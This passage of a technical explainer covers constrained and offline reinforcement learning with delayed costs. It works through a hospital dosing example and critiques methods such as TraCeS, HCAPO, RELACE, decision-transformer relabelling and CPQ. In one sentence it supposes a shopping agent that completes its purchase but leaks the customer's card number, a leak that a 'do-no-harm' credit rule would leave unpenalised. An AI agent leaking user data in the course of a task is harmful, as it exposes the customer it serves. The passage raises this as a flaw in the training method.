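| No infection | 0.25 | 0 | 0.05 |
| All patients | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

An ordinary baseline subtracts 0.10 from every patient's cost. The counterfactual baseline subtracts 0.55 if the patient had the infection and 0.05 otherwise. If a low-dose patient caught the infection and suffered toxicity, the cost attributed to the low dose falls from 0.90 to 0.45. If a high-dose patient suffered toxicity without an infection, the cost attributed to the high dose rises from 0.90 to 0.95.

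The two doses still get average cost advantages of 0.20 and −0.05, so the baseline hasn't changed what the agent learns in the long run. The average squared size of the learning signal falls from 0.09 to 0.0675. Mesnard and colleagues prove that a baseline of this kind never increases that average.

The proof requires the later information to be independent of the action, given the state. Suppose the baseline used a blood test that is abnormal after every high dose and normal after every low dose. The baseline would then be 0.30 for high-dose patients and 0.05 for low-dose patients. Each group's average cost equals its own baseline, so both advantages are 0 and the agent learns nothing about the difference between the doses. A milder version of this error, which is easier to miss, occurs if the high dose weakens the immune system and so causes some of the infections. If the baseline is higher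 for infected patients, subtracting it also removes part of the harm caused by the dose.

When the later information Φ does depend on the action, Mesnard and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the baseline by π(a | s)/P(a | s, Φ). This removes the bias but can add so much noise that the baseline no longer helps. The correction also fails if Φ rules out any action, as the perfectly revealing blood test does. If Φ is the total cost itself, the corrected formula becomes the hindsight score (1 − π/h) × Z. It fails for untreated patients for the same reason, because toxicity rules out the possibility that the patient was not treated.

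Someone with enough knowledge can pick Φ by hand. A hospital might use records of which wards had an outbreak, if it is sure that the dose didn't affect who caught the infection. Mesnard and colleagues prefer to have the agent learn Φ from the whole run, under a constraint that keeps out information about its own actions. They report that this performs better than ordinary methods in environments they designed to have outside noise, long-term effects and interleaved tasks.

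That constraint is harder to satisfy when penalties are late, because with a longer delay the first decision influences a larger share of the events before the penalty, and a smaller share is due to chance alone.

### Moving the penalty to an earlier step

*RUDDER* uses return redistribution, which replaces the delayed cost with a cost for each step. A network predicts the final total after each step, and the change in that prediction becomes the step's cost. Suppose the predicted cost is 0.10 before a patient gets a dose. A high dose at step 0 raises it to 0.30, so step 0 gets a cost of 0.20. If toxicity appears at step 5, the prediction rises to 1, and step 5 gets the remaining 0.70. These two costs and the starting prediction of 0.10 add up to the original cost of 1. If the patient stays well, step 5 gets −0.30 and the total is 0.

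The agent now gets a signal when it makes the decision, but that signal is only as accurate as the network's prediction. Like a cost critic, the network has to learn from late outcomes that the high dose is risky.

### Learning a cost from a verdict on the run

All these methods need a measured cost, but often a person can say only whether a run was acceptable. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) gives the example of a car that leaves its lane to avoid a pothole. This may be fine at low speed and dangerous at high speed, and no simple formula for time spent outside the lane captures the difference. The method learns a cost for each step from "safe" or "unsafe" labels on whole runs or on the first part of a run. It does not need the true cost or the limit.

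A network reads the run step by step and gives each step a score between 0 and 1. The product of the scores so far is the predicted probability that the run is still safe. If this probability is 0.95 after the first step, 0.95 after the second and 0.57 after the third, the scores are

0.95, then 0.95/0.95 = 1, then 0.57/0.95 = 0.6

The second step did nothing to make a violation more likely, while the third cut the chance of still being safe by 40%.

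Training compares only the product of each run's scores with the run's label, so a single run with a product of 0.57 could just as well have the scores 0.57, 1 and 1. Other runs determine which step gets the low score. If the third step often appears in unsafe runs and rarely in safe ones, a low score there fits the labels best. Low and colleagues describe the scores as a substitute that is useful for control, and don't claim to recover the true cost of each step.

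Ordinary constrained training needs costs that add up, and logarithms turn the product into a sum. Each step's cost is the negative logarithm of its score, so the three steps cost 0.05, 0 and 0.51. Suppose the user wants at least a share q of runs to be safe. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the logarithms is never higher than the logarithm of the average. A policy therefore meets the requirement, if the predictions are right, whenever

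average total of −log(score) ≤ −log q

Low and colleagues set q to 0.9, which gives a budget of 0.105. PPO-Lagrangian can then train the policy with these costs as usual.

For the hospital, q = 0.9 matches the toxicity budget of 0.10. Suppose the network predicts safety from the dose alone, with a probability of 0.70 for the high dose and 0.95 for the low dose. The costs are then 0.357 and 0.051, and the hospital may give the high dose to 17.7% of its patients instead of 20%. Toxicity would be 9.4%, so the limit is slightly stricter than the budget because of Jensen's inequality.

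A better network makes the method far more cautious. Suppose the network's input includes the injury at step 5 and the network correctly identifies the unsafe runs. An injured patient's score should then be 0, which has an infinite cost, so the method caps the cost of a step at 7. The average cost stays within 0.105 only if at most 1.5% of patients suffer toxicity, and even giving everyone the low dose would break that limit. Low and colleagues expect the gap from Jensen's inequality to shrink as the network becomes more stable during training. But a network that classifies every run with near certainty gives each one a probability near 1 or 0, and the gap is then large unless nearly every run is safe.

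### Can safety be regained?

Since no score can be above 1, the predicted probability of safety can only stay level or fall. This fits irreversible violations, such as a death or a total cost that has passed its limit, but not every prediction about them.

The antidote at step 3 lowers the risk after a high dose from 0.30 to 0.10, so the forecast probability of a safe outcome should rise from 0.70 to 0.90 when the patient gets it. That rise would need a step 3 score of 0.90/0.70 ≈ 1.29, but scores cannot exceed 1. The network can therefore match the final labels only if the dose's own score is at least 0.90. If the dose gets 0.90, step 3 can get 1 with the antidote and 0.70/0.90 ≈ 0.78 without it. If the dose gets 1, step 3 can get 0.90 with the antidote and 0.70 without it, and the dose appears harmless. The final products are correct in both cases, but between the dose and step 3 the patient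 looks safer than the forecast of 0.70.

The same problem can occur without any forecast. For example, an alarming blood test at step 3 might lower the probability that a patient has not yet been injured to 0.60, and a clear scan at step 4 might then raise it to 0.99. The probability can rise even though an injury can't be undone, because the evidence for one can weaken. Low and colleagues' argument that the true probability never rises holds only if the run so far is enough to determine whether a violation has happened.

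### What discounting does to the limit

For tasks that continue indefinitely, Low and colleagues discount the step costs. No cost is negative, so discounting can only lower the total. But the limit stays at −log q, so Jensen's inequality no longer guarantees that a share q of runs is safe.

Suppose again that the network receives only the dose as input, and that the cost occurs at step 5. At γ = 0.99, the permitted share of high doses rises from 17.7% to 19.5%, which uses up most of the safety margin. At γ = 0.9, the share rises to 42% and toxicity to 15%. With γ = 0.99 and a cost at step 200, a policy could meet a 90% safety requirement even though only about 46% of its runs were safe.

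The published settings include a discount factor of γ = 0.99, and several tasks last 1,000 steps. The effect of discounting depends on where it is applied. PPO-Lagrangian usually sets its multiplier from undiscounted cost totals. If the method here does the same, the guarantee on the cost limit still holds, and only the cost critic undervalues late violations.

### TraCeS compared with known costs

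Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on twelve simulated robot tasks with eight seeds. The simulator had a true cost and a limit of 25, which they used to produce the labels but hid from TraCeS. PPO-Lagrangian had access to both. These are the results for eight of the tasks, as reward / cost:

| Task | TraCeS | PPO-Lagrangian with known costs |
|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 43.2 / 16.2 | 46.6 / 21.5 |
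| PointCircle2 | 41.1 / 19.8 | 41.7 / 29.1 |
| CarCircle1 | 17.4 / 11.3 | 18.3 / 23.5 |
| CarCircle2 | 15.2 / 11.9 | 16.2 / 28.3 |
| Ant | 2,885 / 19.5 | 3,313 / 14.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,373 / 22.4 | 3,008 / 2.1 |
| Hopper | 1,611 / 17.1 | 1,046 / 29.1 |
| Walker2d | 2,211 / 24.1 | 2,682 / 10.3 |

TraCeS stayed within the limit on all eight tasks, while PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it on three. But because TraCeS did not know the cost, it earned less reward on seven tasks. On HalfCheetah, it earned 21% less and also incurred a higher cost.

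A simpler method, which learned one cost function and one limit from the same kind of labels, exceeded the true limit on five of the eight tasks. On Hopper its average cost was 284. This is fairly strong evidence that the step scores help. In a small trial, a person labelled runs by whether the HalfCheetah robot fell within 150 steps. With 100 labelled runs per seed, TraCeS kept more runs free of violations than the simpler method did.

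In the eight tasks above, the simulator labelled the run so far every 20 steps, so a run of 1,000 steps had 50 labels rather than one. HalfCheetah needed about 2,750 labelled runs, or roughly 137,000 labels if each run had all 50. The network had also trained on an existing dataset before policy training began. Low and colleagues report that the method remains robust when the labels are further apart.

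Their checks on the scores matter more for the question of blame, and they show that the inferred cost usually peaks near the step where the true total passes the limit of 25. They treat this as a success, and it shows that the network can identify when a violation occurs. But the unsafe step that takes the total over the limit is no worse than the unsafe steps before it, and it gets most of the blame because it came last.

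In the dose example, finding the date of the injury would also fail to identify the decision that caused it. A high-dose patient would correctly be labeled safe at step 3, since no injury has appeared yet, so the probability of safety would drop only at step 5. TraCeS would have used labels alone to reconstruct the hospital's original cost signal, including its five-step delay. That is useful if nobody has recorded the cost, but the cost critic would still have to trace the injury back to the dose. TraCeS does give the critic and the policy the network's summary of the run so far, which helps them if the summary retains the dose.

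### Hindsight for language-model agents

Language models make h easier to estimate. A developer can add the final outcome to the prompt and measure the probability the model then assigns to each action it took. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced this in a method called HCAPO. HCAPO uses the resulting weights to adjust the credit for each action, in addition to the score that GRPO gives the whole run.

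In the theory, each hindsight probability is divided by the action's original probability, but HCAPO divides it by the average hindsight probability of all actions in the run. Suppose a run has two actions. The first is routine, and its probability is 0.9 both before and after the model is given the outcome. The second action's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6.

| Action | True ratio | HCAPO weight | RELACE weight |
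|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Pivotal | 3 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

HCAPO gives more credit to routine actions because the model assigns them a high probability whatever the outcome. Chakrabarti and Indurthi correct this in RELACE, which scores each action with and without the outcome, takes the ratio of the two scores, and divides it by the average ratio over the run. RELACE also compares actions taken in the same observed state in different runs.

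Both methods train agents for ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. With a 7-billion-parameter model, RELACE succeeded on 97.7% of ALFWorld tasks and 82.3% of WebShop tasks. The RELACE paper lists HCAPO at 91.4% and 73.8%. But Tan and colleagues also report 96.9% on ALFWorld for a version of HCAPO that spreads credit over neighbouring steps, as RELACE does, so most of the gap there may come from that feature. On WebShop with a smaller model, using hindsight scores without the correction gave 75.8%, against 79.4% for the full method. RELACE's results varied by about 2.7 points between runs, so this comparison suggests that the correction helps but does not prove it.

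Both methods would need changes to handle costs. Their weights multiply the final reward, so they have no effect on a failed run with a reward of 0. A developer could replace the reward with a cost of 1 for a harmful run, and the weights would then affect harmful runs. But both methods cancel any negative adjustment to single actions in a successful run, a rule that Tan and colleagues call "do-no-harm". If a shopping agent bought the right product but leaked the customer's card number, this rule would cancel any penalty for the leak. Both papers tested only how well agents completed their tasks.

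The scores also reflect what a language model rates as plausible, which may differ from what caused the outcome. Chakrabarti and Indurthi say their weights measure relevance, not causal contribution. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, makes the same point about HCAPO, noting that knowing the outcome is not enough to tell luck from cause. Two other methods in the survey come closer to a counterfactual. C3 replaces one turn with a default and has a language model predict how the run would have continued. CCPO treats each turn like a medical treatment and estimates its effect. This estimate is valid only if no hidden factor influenced both the action and the outcome.

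Zhang describes a more reliable check, in which a developer restores the environment to its exact state before an action, runs the original action and an alternative, and lets the same policy finish both runs. The average difference is an unbiased estimate of the action's effect. This is often possible with software, though not with hospital patients. If an agent deleted a folder, the developer would need to restore the files as well as the conversation, because feeding the same text back to the model doesn't bring the folder back.

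Of these methods, *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a cost limit. It uses a PID-controlled multiplier to limit the compensation that a customer-service agent for food delivery may pay out. A second language model scores each turn on qualities such as empathy and compliance with company rules, but the penalty for compensation always falls on the turn in which the agent grants it. If a careless reply in the second turn makes a customer so angry that only a refund will help in the eighth, the whole penalty falls on the eighth turn.

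## What can be learned by relabelling past outcomes?

A hospital can also go back to its stored records and change their labels in the light of what happened later. Four different operations share the name relabelling:

| Operation | What it does to a stored course of treatment |
|---|---|
| Outcome relabelling | Fills in the injury, or its absence, once it is known |
| Goal relabelling | Treats the result the patient reached as the result the doctor wanted |
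| Budget relabelling | Treats the cost of the course as the budget it had to meet |
| Counterfactual relabelling | Changes the dose and fills in a modelled outcome |

Only outcome relabelling adds a new fact to the records. The other methods reuse facts the hospital already has, and each assumes something about why the outcome occurred.

### Filling in a late outcome

At step 0, the hospital stores the patient's state and dose and marks the cost as unknown. When follow-up ends, it enters a cost of 0 or 1 at step 5 and calculates the total cost still to come at every earlier step. For an injured patient, that total is 1 from step 0 onward. A cost critic can use these totals as Monte Carlo targets.

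Entering 0 while the outcome is still open can make the estimated risk too low. Suppose 100 of 200 high-dose patients have finished follow-up and 30 of them were injured. If the other 100 count as uninjured, the estimated risk falls from 0.30 to 0.15. Leaving out open cases avoids this error but can make the estimate too high. If some injuries appear at step 2 and the hospital closes those cases at once, the closed cases will contain too high a share of injuries until the uninjured patients reach step 5.

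### Treating the result as the goal

A hockey player who misses the net to the right has still learned how to hit a net that stands further right. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, turned this idea into an algorithm:

1. Give the policy and the value function a goal as an extra input, and run an episode with some goal g.
2. Store every step with g and the reward it earned under g.
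3. Pick one or more goals that the episode did reach, such as its final state.
4. Store every step again with each of these goals, and recalculate the reward.
5. Train on all the stored steps with a method that can learn from another policy's actions.

This is legitimate because the goal affects what the agent chooses but not how the environment responds.

In one test, the agent had to turn a row of bits into a target row by flipping one bit at a time, and it received −1 for every step until the rows matched. A standard algorithm solved the task for up to 13 bits, or up to 50 with relabelling. With relabelling, a simulated robot arm also learned to push, slide and lift objects almost perfectly, while the same algorithm without relabelling solved none of these tasks. The best substitute goals were states reached later in the same episode.

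*GCHR* (2025) builds on this method but notes that relabelled steps earn positive rewards by construction. This helps when the agent's actions determine the result but misleads when chance does. Suppose the hospital stores each course of treatment once with the goal "no toxicity" and once with its actual result as the goal. Of every 100 high-dose patients, the 70 who stay well appear twice under the goal "no toxicity", both times as successes. The 30 injured patients appear under that goal only once, as failures, because their second copy has the goal "toxicity". The estimated risk is therefore 30/170 ≈ 0.18 instead of 0.30 for the high dose, and 5/195 ≈ 0.03 instead of 0.05 for the low dose. With these estimates, the hospital would give 49% of its patients the high dose, and true toxicity would reach 17%.

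### Treating the cost as the budget

A decision transformer is a network that learns to predict the logged action from the recent states and actions and the reward still to come. It has no critic. In *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) also label each step with the cost still to come, so a trajectory with a total cost of 3 becomes an example of how to act with a budget of 3. When the trained network is used, the user sets a target reward and a cost budget, and the program subtracts each reward and cost from them as it occurs. The user can change the budget without retraining the network.

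The two targets may conflict. If no logged trajectory with a cost of 3 earned more than 60, a request for a reward of 80 at that cost might lead the network to exceed the budget. Liu and colleagues therefore add artificial examples:

1. Pick a budget κ at random from the range of costs in the log.
2. Pick a target reward ρ above the highest reward logged at that cost.
3. Find the trajectory with the highest reward among those that cost at most κ.
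4. Copy it, add ρ minus its actual reward to every reward label, and add κ minus its actual cost to every cost label.

If the cost labels of a trajectory are 3, 3, 1 and 0, its copy for a budget of 5 has the labels 5, 5, 3 and 2. The network learns from such copies to imitate the best trajectory within the budget when it can't meet both targets. Without these copies, the average cost in the tests rose from 0.72 to 1.54 times the limit.

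Liu and colleagues list the need for immediate reward and cost feedback as a limitation. The remaining budget, like any running total of cost, doesn't reflect a late injury until the injury appears.

Su, Peng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a budget is an upper limit, not a target to hit exactly. Their method removes every trajectory that exceeds the limit, then raises the cost labels of the rest so that each one starts with the full budget. The network can then learn from all the safe trajectories, not just the few whose total cost is almost exactly the limit. They report meeting the limit on 35 of 38 tasks. However, the network learns for a single limit, chosen before training. The later method in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the budget adjustable.

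### Treating a missed region as one to avoid

*Prompting Decision Transformers for Zero-Shot Reach-Avoid Policies* (Li and Zitnik, 2025) extends relabelling to regions an agent should avoid. Its Reach-Avoid Decision Transformer (RADT) learns from random movements, with no reward or cost signal. The last state of each trajectory becomes its goal. The program then draws random boxes in the state space and labels the trajectory 1 if it missed them all and 0 if it entered any. It also copies the trajectory and draws new boxes until the label flips, so the network trains on the same movements once as a success and once as a failure. When the trained network is used, its prompt contains the goal, the boxes to avoid and the label 1.

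In one task, a simulated robot arm had to reach a point without passing through a box. RADT trained with boxes up to 0.16 wide. Its main competitor, a Lagrangian method called AM-Lag, trained anew for each width. The cost is the average share of steps spent inside the box:

| Box width | RADT | AM-Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.049 | 0.011 |
| 0.20 | 0.164 | 0.255 |
| 0.24 | 0.409 | 0.457 |

RADT's results are good evidence that it is flexible, but weak evidence that it is safe. The 35.7% improvement in the paper's abstract matches the result for a box width of 0.20. At the width both methods had trained on, RADT's cost was more than four times AM-Lag's, although Li and Zitnik call the two comparable. With the widest box, the arm reached its goal every time but was in the region it should have avoided for 41% of its steps.

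In a maze, RADT was trained with up to three regions to avoid and then tested with four to seven. AM-Lag was again trained separately for each number of regions, but RADT had a slightly lower average cost and reached the goal in 83% to 87% of episodes, compared with 74% to 78% for AM-Lag.

The last task used a simulated network of 15 genes from the developing mouse heart. RADT had to steer a cell to a target state while avoiding the intermediate state it had visited most often when given no state to avoid. From one starting point, it avoided that state completely by taking a longer path, and from another, it visited the state less often. From a third, it could not avoid the state but spent fewer steps there. Chance partly determines how the cell changes, so a trajectory can miss the forbidden state by luck and still serve as an example of how to avoid it.

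### When luck looks like skill

Suppose the hospital's log contains 1,000 courses, half with each dose. In 350 of them, the benefit was 10 and no toxicity followed. All 350 used the high dose, since the low dose brings a benefit of only 6. A policy conditioned on a benefit of 10 and no toxicity therefore gives everyone the high dose, and 30% of patients suffer toxicity. The other 150 high-dose courses in the log led to toxicity, but they have a different outcome label, so they don't influence the choice.

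Outcome conditioning uses the hindsight probability h itself as the policy, without dividing it by how often the doctors chose that dose anyway.

More data would not help. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show this with a gambling task in which one action always pays 1 and another sometimes pays 1 but loses 2.5 on average. Of the logged runs that end with a payment of 1, a third took the gamble. A policy conditioned on a payment of 1 takes it equally often, so its average payment is

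⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17

There is a proof that a policy trained on relabelled outcomes can reliably achieve an outcome only if knowing that outcome does not change the probabilities of what the environment does next. The outcome "no toxicity" does not meet this condition, because the risk of toxicity after a high dose is 0.30 overall but 0 among courses labelled "no toxicity".

Both budget methods have this problem. With a limit of 0.10, Su and colleagues' filter removes every injured patient and keeps the 70% of high-dose patients who stayed well. Liu and colleagues' artificial examples make the problem worse. For any budget below 1, the highest-reward course within the budget belongs to a high-dose patient who stayed well, so that course becomes the example to imitate for requests no dose can satisfy.

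### Taking luck out of the labels

Liu and colleagues recognise the problem, but they treat lucky trajectories as rare outliers. One of their corrections picks at random among several trajectories close to the best one. Another filters out trajectories whose combination of reward and cost is unusual. In a drone task, they gave up to 2% of the costly trajectories a falsely low cost. Random picking kept the average cost below the limit throughout, while the filter failed at 2%.

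In the dose example, neither correction would work, because most high-dose patients are not injured. Liu and colleagues also suggest discarding the trajectories with the least likely transitions. That would remove the injured patients first, since injury is the less likely outcome after either dose. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial examples may still fail on extremely noisy data.

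Paster and colleagues change the label instead. Their method, ESPER, works in three stages:

1. One network sorts trajectories into groups, while another tries to predict the next state from the history and the group. The sorting network learns to make the group useless for this prediction but still informative about the agent's actions.
2. Each trajectory receives the average return of its group as its label.
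3. The policy learns to predict actions from the state and this average.

For the hospital, the groups would be the two doses. If the hospital averaged costs in the same way, it would label every high-dose course "benefit 10, toxicity 0.30" and every low-dose course "benefit 6, toxicity 0.05". The data would no longer contain any example of a benefit of 10 without risk.

On a scale where 1 is the best possible average, ESPER scored 0.99 at Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random, while ordinary return conditioning scored 0.80. On the puzzle game 2048, ESPER scored 0.81 and ordinary return conditioning scored 0.57.

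The user still has to request something achievable. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) notes that in a random environment, the best achievable return has to be estimated because the log doesn't show it directly. The averaged toxicity labels are also estimates, in their case of Q_C. Correcting for luck therefore again requires a cost critic, which needs enough injuries in the log to learn from.

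### Changing the dose in the record

Counterfactual relabelling tries to keep each patient's luck and change only the treatment. It uses a structural causal model, which writes the outcome as a function of the patient's state, the dose and a hidden quantity U. U stands for everything else that affects the result, and it stays the same whichever dose the patient gets. The procedure is as follows:

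1. Take a stored course and work out which values of U fit what happened.
2. Change the dose.
3. Calculate the outcome for the new dose with the same U.
4. Store the result as an extra training example.

An ordinary simulator would skip step 1 and give every patient a new 5% chance of toxicity on the low dose. The counterfactual question is how likely it is that a particular patient who suffered toxicity on the high dose would have avoided it on the low dose.

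The records can't settle this. Let a be the share of all patients whom either dose would injure. The two toxicity rates then determine the other shares:

| Patients | Share |
|---|---|
| Injured by either dose | a |
| Injured only by the high dose | 0.30 − a |
| Injured only by the low dose | 0.05 − a |
| Injured by neither | 0.65 + a |

No share can be negative, so a lies between 0 and 0.05. The chance of escape, (0.30 − a)/0.30, therefore lies between 0.833 and 1. A randomised trial of any size would confirm the rates of 0.30 and 0.05 but would not narrow this range, because each patient gets only one dose.

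Different structural models fit these rates equally well but give different chances that a patient injured by the high dose would have avoided injury on the low dose. Let U be a uniform random number between 0 and 1 for each patient, and suppose the high dose injures patients with U below 0.30. If the low dose injures those with U below 0.05, the chance is 0.833. If it injures those with U above 0.95, the chance is 1. If independent random numbers decide the effect of each dose, the chance is 0.95.

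### What a Gumbel-max model assumes

A Gumbel-max model picks one answer from this range. For each possible outcome k, it draws an independent random number G_k from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the right. The outcome is the k with the highest value of

log P(k | dose) + G_k

This reproduces the correct probabilities for each dose. It also assumes that a patient would have the same numbers G_k on either dose, so changing the dose can move a patient from one outcome to another only if the new outcome has become more likely relative to the old one.

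Switching from the high to the low dose multiplies the probability of no toxicity by 0.95/0.70 ≈ 1.36 and that of toxicity by 0.05/0.30 ≈ 0.17. A patient who stayed well on the high dose would therefore have stayed well on the low dose too. So a is 0.05 and the chance of escape is 0.833.

With only two outcomes, the model amounts to assuming that the high dose never protects anyone. This seems reasonable for drug toxicity, but it could be wrong if patients had to take the low dose for longer, because the longer treatment might injure some who would have tolerated a short, strong course. With three or more outcomes, such as no injury, mild injury and severe injury, the rule about relative likelihood may still leave a range of answers. The single number then also depends on the choice of the Gumbel distribution, and the records can't be used to check that choice.

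For training, the choice of model matters less if the hospital relabels every high-dose course, because all the models above then give the low dose an average toxicity of 0.05. If the hospital relabels only the injured patients, in order to learn from accidents, the low dose appears to have a risk of 0.167 in the Gumbel-max model and 0 in the model where it injures those with U above 0.95. In either case, the modelled outcomes contain no new evidence about the drug. If the log understates the risk of the high dose, a model fitted to the log will repeat the error in every course it fills in.

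### Limiting harm case by case

A rule against making patients worse off requires an answer to the counterfactual question, while a cost budget doesn't, because it only limits an injury rate. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Learning with Harm Constraints* (Chaoge, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a treatment as harmful to a person if the outcome is worse than it would have been under the alternative. The treatment harm rate is the share of people harmed, and the treatment harm quantity also counts how much worse off they are. The method maximises the average outcome while keeping one or both below a limit.

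They compare a treatment that helps 70% of people and harms 20% with one that helps 40% and harms nobody. The first has the better average effect, but they argue that doctors should prefer the harmless one when the stakes are high.

If the hospital compares the high dose with the low dose and looks only at toxicity, the high dose harms the patients whom it would injure but the low dose would not. They make up between 25% and 30% of patients. To harm at most 5% of its patients in this way, the hospital can give the high dose to 20% of them if the share is 25%, but only to 16.7% if it is 30%. Earlier work by Li and colleagues used the worst case, which is safe but can give up a lot of benefit.

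To get a single number, Chaoge and colleagues assume that a person's outcome under treatment t is

Y_t = μ_t + σ_t U

where μ_t and σ_t are the average and the standard deviation for people with the same recorded characteristics. U follows a normal distribution and is the same for both treatments. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution, the harm rate is

Φ((μ₀ − μ₁)/|σ₁ − σ₀|)

Suppose a treatment raises the average health score from 50 to 54 and the standard deviation from 5 to 9. The formula gives a harm rate of Φ(−1) ≈ 16%. If each treatment had its own independent U, the same averages and standard deviations would give a harm rate of 35%. If both standard deviations were 5, the harm rate would be zero under the shared-U model and 29% under the independent model. Chaoge and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test the shared-U assumption with observed data, and that it may fail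 if a treatment works through a mechanism that is absent without the treatment.

They tested the method on data about home visits to young children and about twin births. Because they simulated both outcomes for each person, they knew the true harm rates:

| Data | Limit on harm rate | True harm rate | Without a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home visits | 0.03 | 0.050 | 0.138 |
| Home visits | 0.05 | 0.064 | 0.138 |
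| Twins | 0.02 | 0.046 | 0.092 |
| Twins | 0.04 | 0.067 | 0.092 |

With the strictest limits, the method cut harm by at least half and gave up only 6% to 7% of the gain in welfare. But the true harm rate exceeded the limit in every row, and in one it was more than twice the limit, even though the simulated outcomes followed the shared-U model. Chaoge and colleagues attribute this to estimation error in finite samples and suggest limiting an upper confidence bound on the harm rate instead.

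Such a bound would allow for sampling error but not for a wrong assumption about U. The method also covers only one decision per person, so it doesn't yet address a series of doses. A hospital can check a cost budget by counting injuries among new patients, but it can't check a limit on the harm rate this way.

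## Can a cost limit be met by learning from logged data alone?

In the easiest case, logged data alone is enough to meet a cost limit. Suppose a hospital's doctors chose between a high and a low dose at random for 1,000 patients, with half getting each dose. If 150 of the high-dose patients and 25 of the low-dose patients suffered toxicity, the hospital can estimate both risks by counting. Because these estimates have some sampling error, the hospital would have to give the high dose to about 14% of new patients, instead of 20%, to be 95% confident of staying within the budget of 0.10. The average benefit would fall only from 6.8 to 6.56.

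Offline learning gets much harder when the log lacks some of the actions a policy might choose, or when each patient needs so many decisions that the log contains only a few of the possible sequences. The agent can't correct wrong estimates by trying the missing actions or sequences.

### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the states and actions in the log and those that the new policy produces. Suppose the hospital's dosing pump can also deliver a triple dose, which no doctor has ever given. A network trained on the log will still estimate its benefit and risk. The benefit estimate might be 14, continuing the trend from 6 to 10. The risk estimate could be almost anything, because no training example corrects it. If it is 0.08, the triple dose appears to be within the budget and more beneficial than any other option, so the agent gives it to everyone.

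Such errors become likely when there are many untried actions. Suppose each untried dose has a true risk of 0.60, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.25. The critic has about a 2% chance of estimating the risk of any one dose as below 0.10. With 20 untried doses, the chance that at least one looks acceptable is 37%, and with 100 it is 90%. A policy that maximises reward within the predicted limit will tend to pick those doses.

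An agent that learns by trial and error would give the triple dose, observe the injuries and correct its estimate. An offline agent can't make this correction, and the error spreads because temporal-difference targets use the estimated cost of the action the new policy would take next. Underestimating that cost makes the earlier states that lead to the action look safe too.

The Lagrange multiplier also offers less protection offline. In PPO-Lagrangian, recorded injuries keep raising λ even if the critic is wrong. A policy that has never been run has no recorded injuries, so offline methods have to set λ from predicted costs, and nothing corrects an underestimate. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* that biased cost estimates can distort the multiplier and make the policy either unsafe or too cautious.

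### Caution in opposite directions

The usual remedy is to assume the worst about anything the log doesn't cover, which means a low value for the reward critic and a high one for the cost critic. A safeguard copied from one critic to the other can therefore have the opposite of its intended effect.

Many reward-learning methods train two critics and use the lower estimate. *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zhan and Zhu, 2021) does this for reward but not for cost, because it would tend to underestimate the cost. Hu and colleagues' method, QPT, uses the lower estimate for both, so its cost estimates may be too low to be safe.

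### Raising the cost of unfamiliar actions

A simple offline method would add a cost critic and limit how far the new policy may move from the behaviour policy. Xu and colleagues point out that this limit can conflict with the cost limit. Suppose the doctors gave half of their patients the high dose, and the hospital allows a KL divergence of at most 0.05 from that practice. The new policy must then give the high dose to at least 34% of patients. Its expected cost would be at least about 0.136, which exceeds the cost limit, so no policy satisfies both limits. Deleting the unsafe runs would remove the conflict, but those runs often contain the most rewarding decisions.

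Their own method, constraints-penalised Q-learning (CPQ), doesn't force the policy to imitate the log. It works as follows:

1. Train a generative network on the log so that it can recognise actions that would be unusual in a given state.
2. Sample actions from the current policy and pick out the unusual ones.
3. Train the cost critic on its normal targets while pushing up its estimates for the unusual actions.
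4. Train the reward critic and the policy to treat any action whose estimated cost exceeds the limit as worth nothing.

The loss for the cost critic is

E[(Q_C − target)²] − α E[Q_C(s, unusual action)]

The weight α keeps growing until the estimates for unusual actions reach 1.5 times the limit. For the hospital, the triple dose would end up with an estimated cost of about 0.15, which is enough to rule it out. The target for the reward critic is

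r + γ × 1[Q_C(s′, a′) ≤ d] × Q_R(s′, a′)

where the bracket equals 1 if the estimated cost is within the limit and 0 otherwise.

CPQ's policy update has no Lagrange multiplier λ. Raising the estimated cost of unusual actions also distorts the estimates for familiar actions that resemble them, and Xu and colleagues found that weighting such a critic by λ did not work well. A yes-or-no test depends less on the exact size of each estimate, but it applies to every action separately. The high dose, with a cost of 0.30, fails this test, so CPQ would give everyone the low dose, for a benefit of 6 instead of 6.8.

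Giving a forbidden action a value of 0 is pessimistic only if rewards can't be negative, which the paper assumes. If an agent lost one unit of reward on every step until it finished its task, a forbidden action would have a higher value than any safe one.

### Looking for harm further ahead

Feasibility methods use the log to find the states from which the agent can still avoid every violation. FISOR (2024) estimates the largest set of such states that the log supports. It maximises reward inside that set and minimises risk outside it. It chooses actions by imitating logged ones, with more weight on the better ones.

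Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, combine this idea with caution in both critics. Their method, FASP, first gives each logged state and action a feasibility score:

F(s, a) = E[the largest value of γᵗcₜ over the next H steps]

With γ = 0.95 and a threshold of 0.5, the score can detect an inevitable cost of 1 up to about 14 steps ahead. A generative network then produces artificial states and actions. Some resemble logged cases with high scores, and others lie just outside the range of the log. FASP raises the cost estimates and lowers the reward estimates for both groups.

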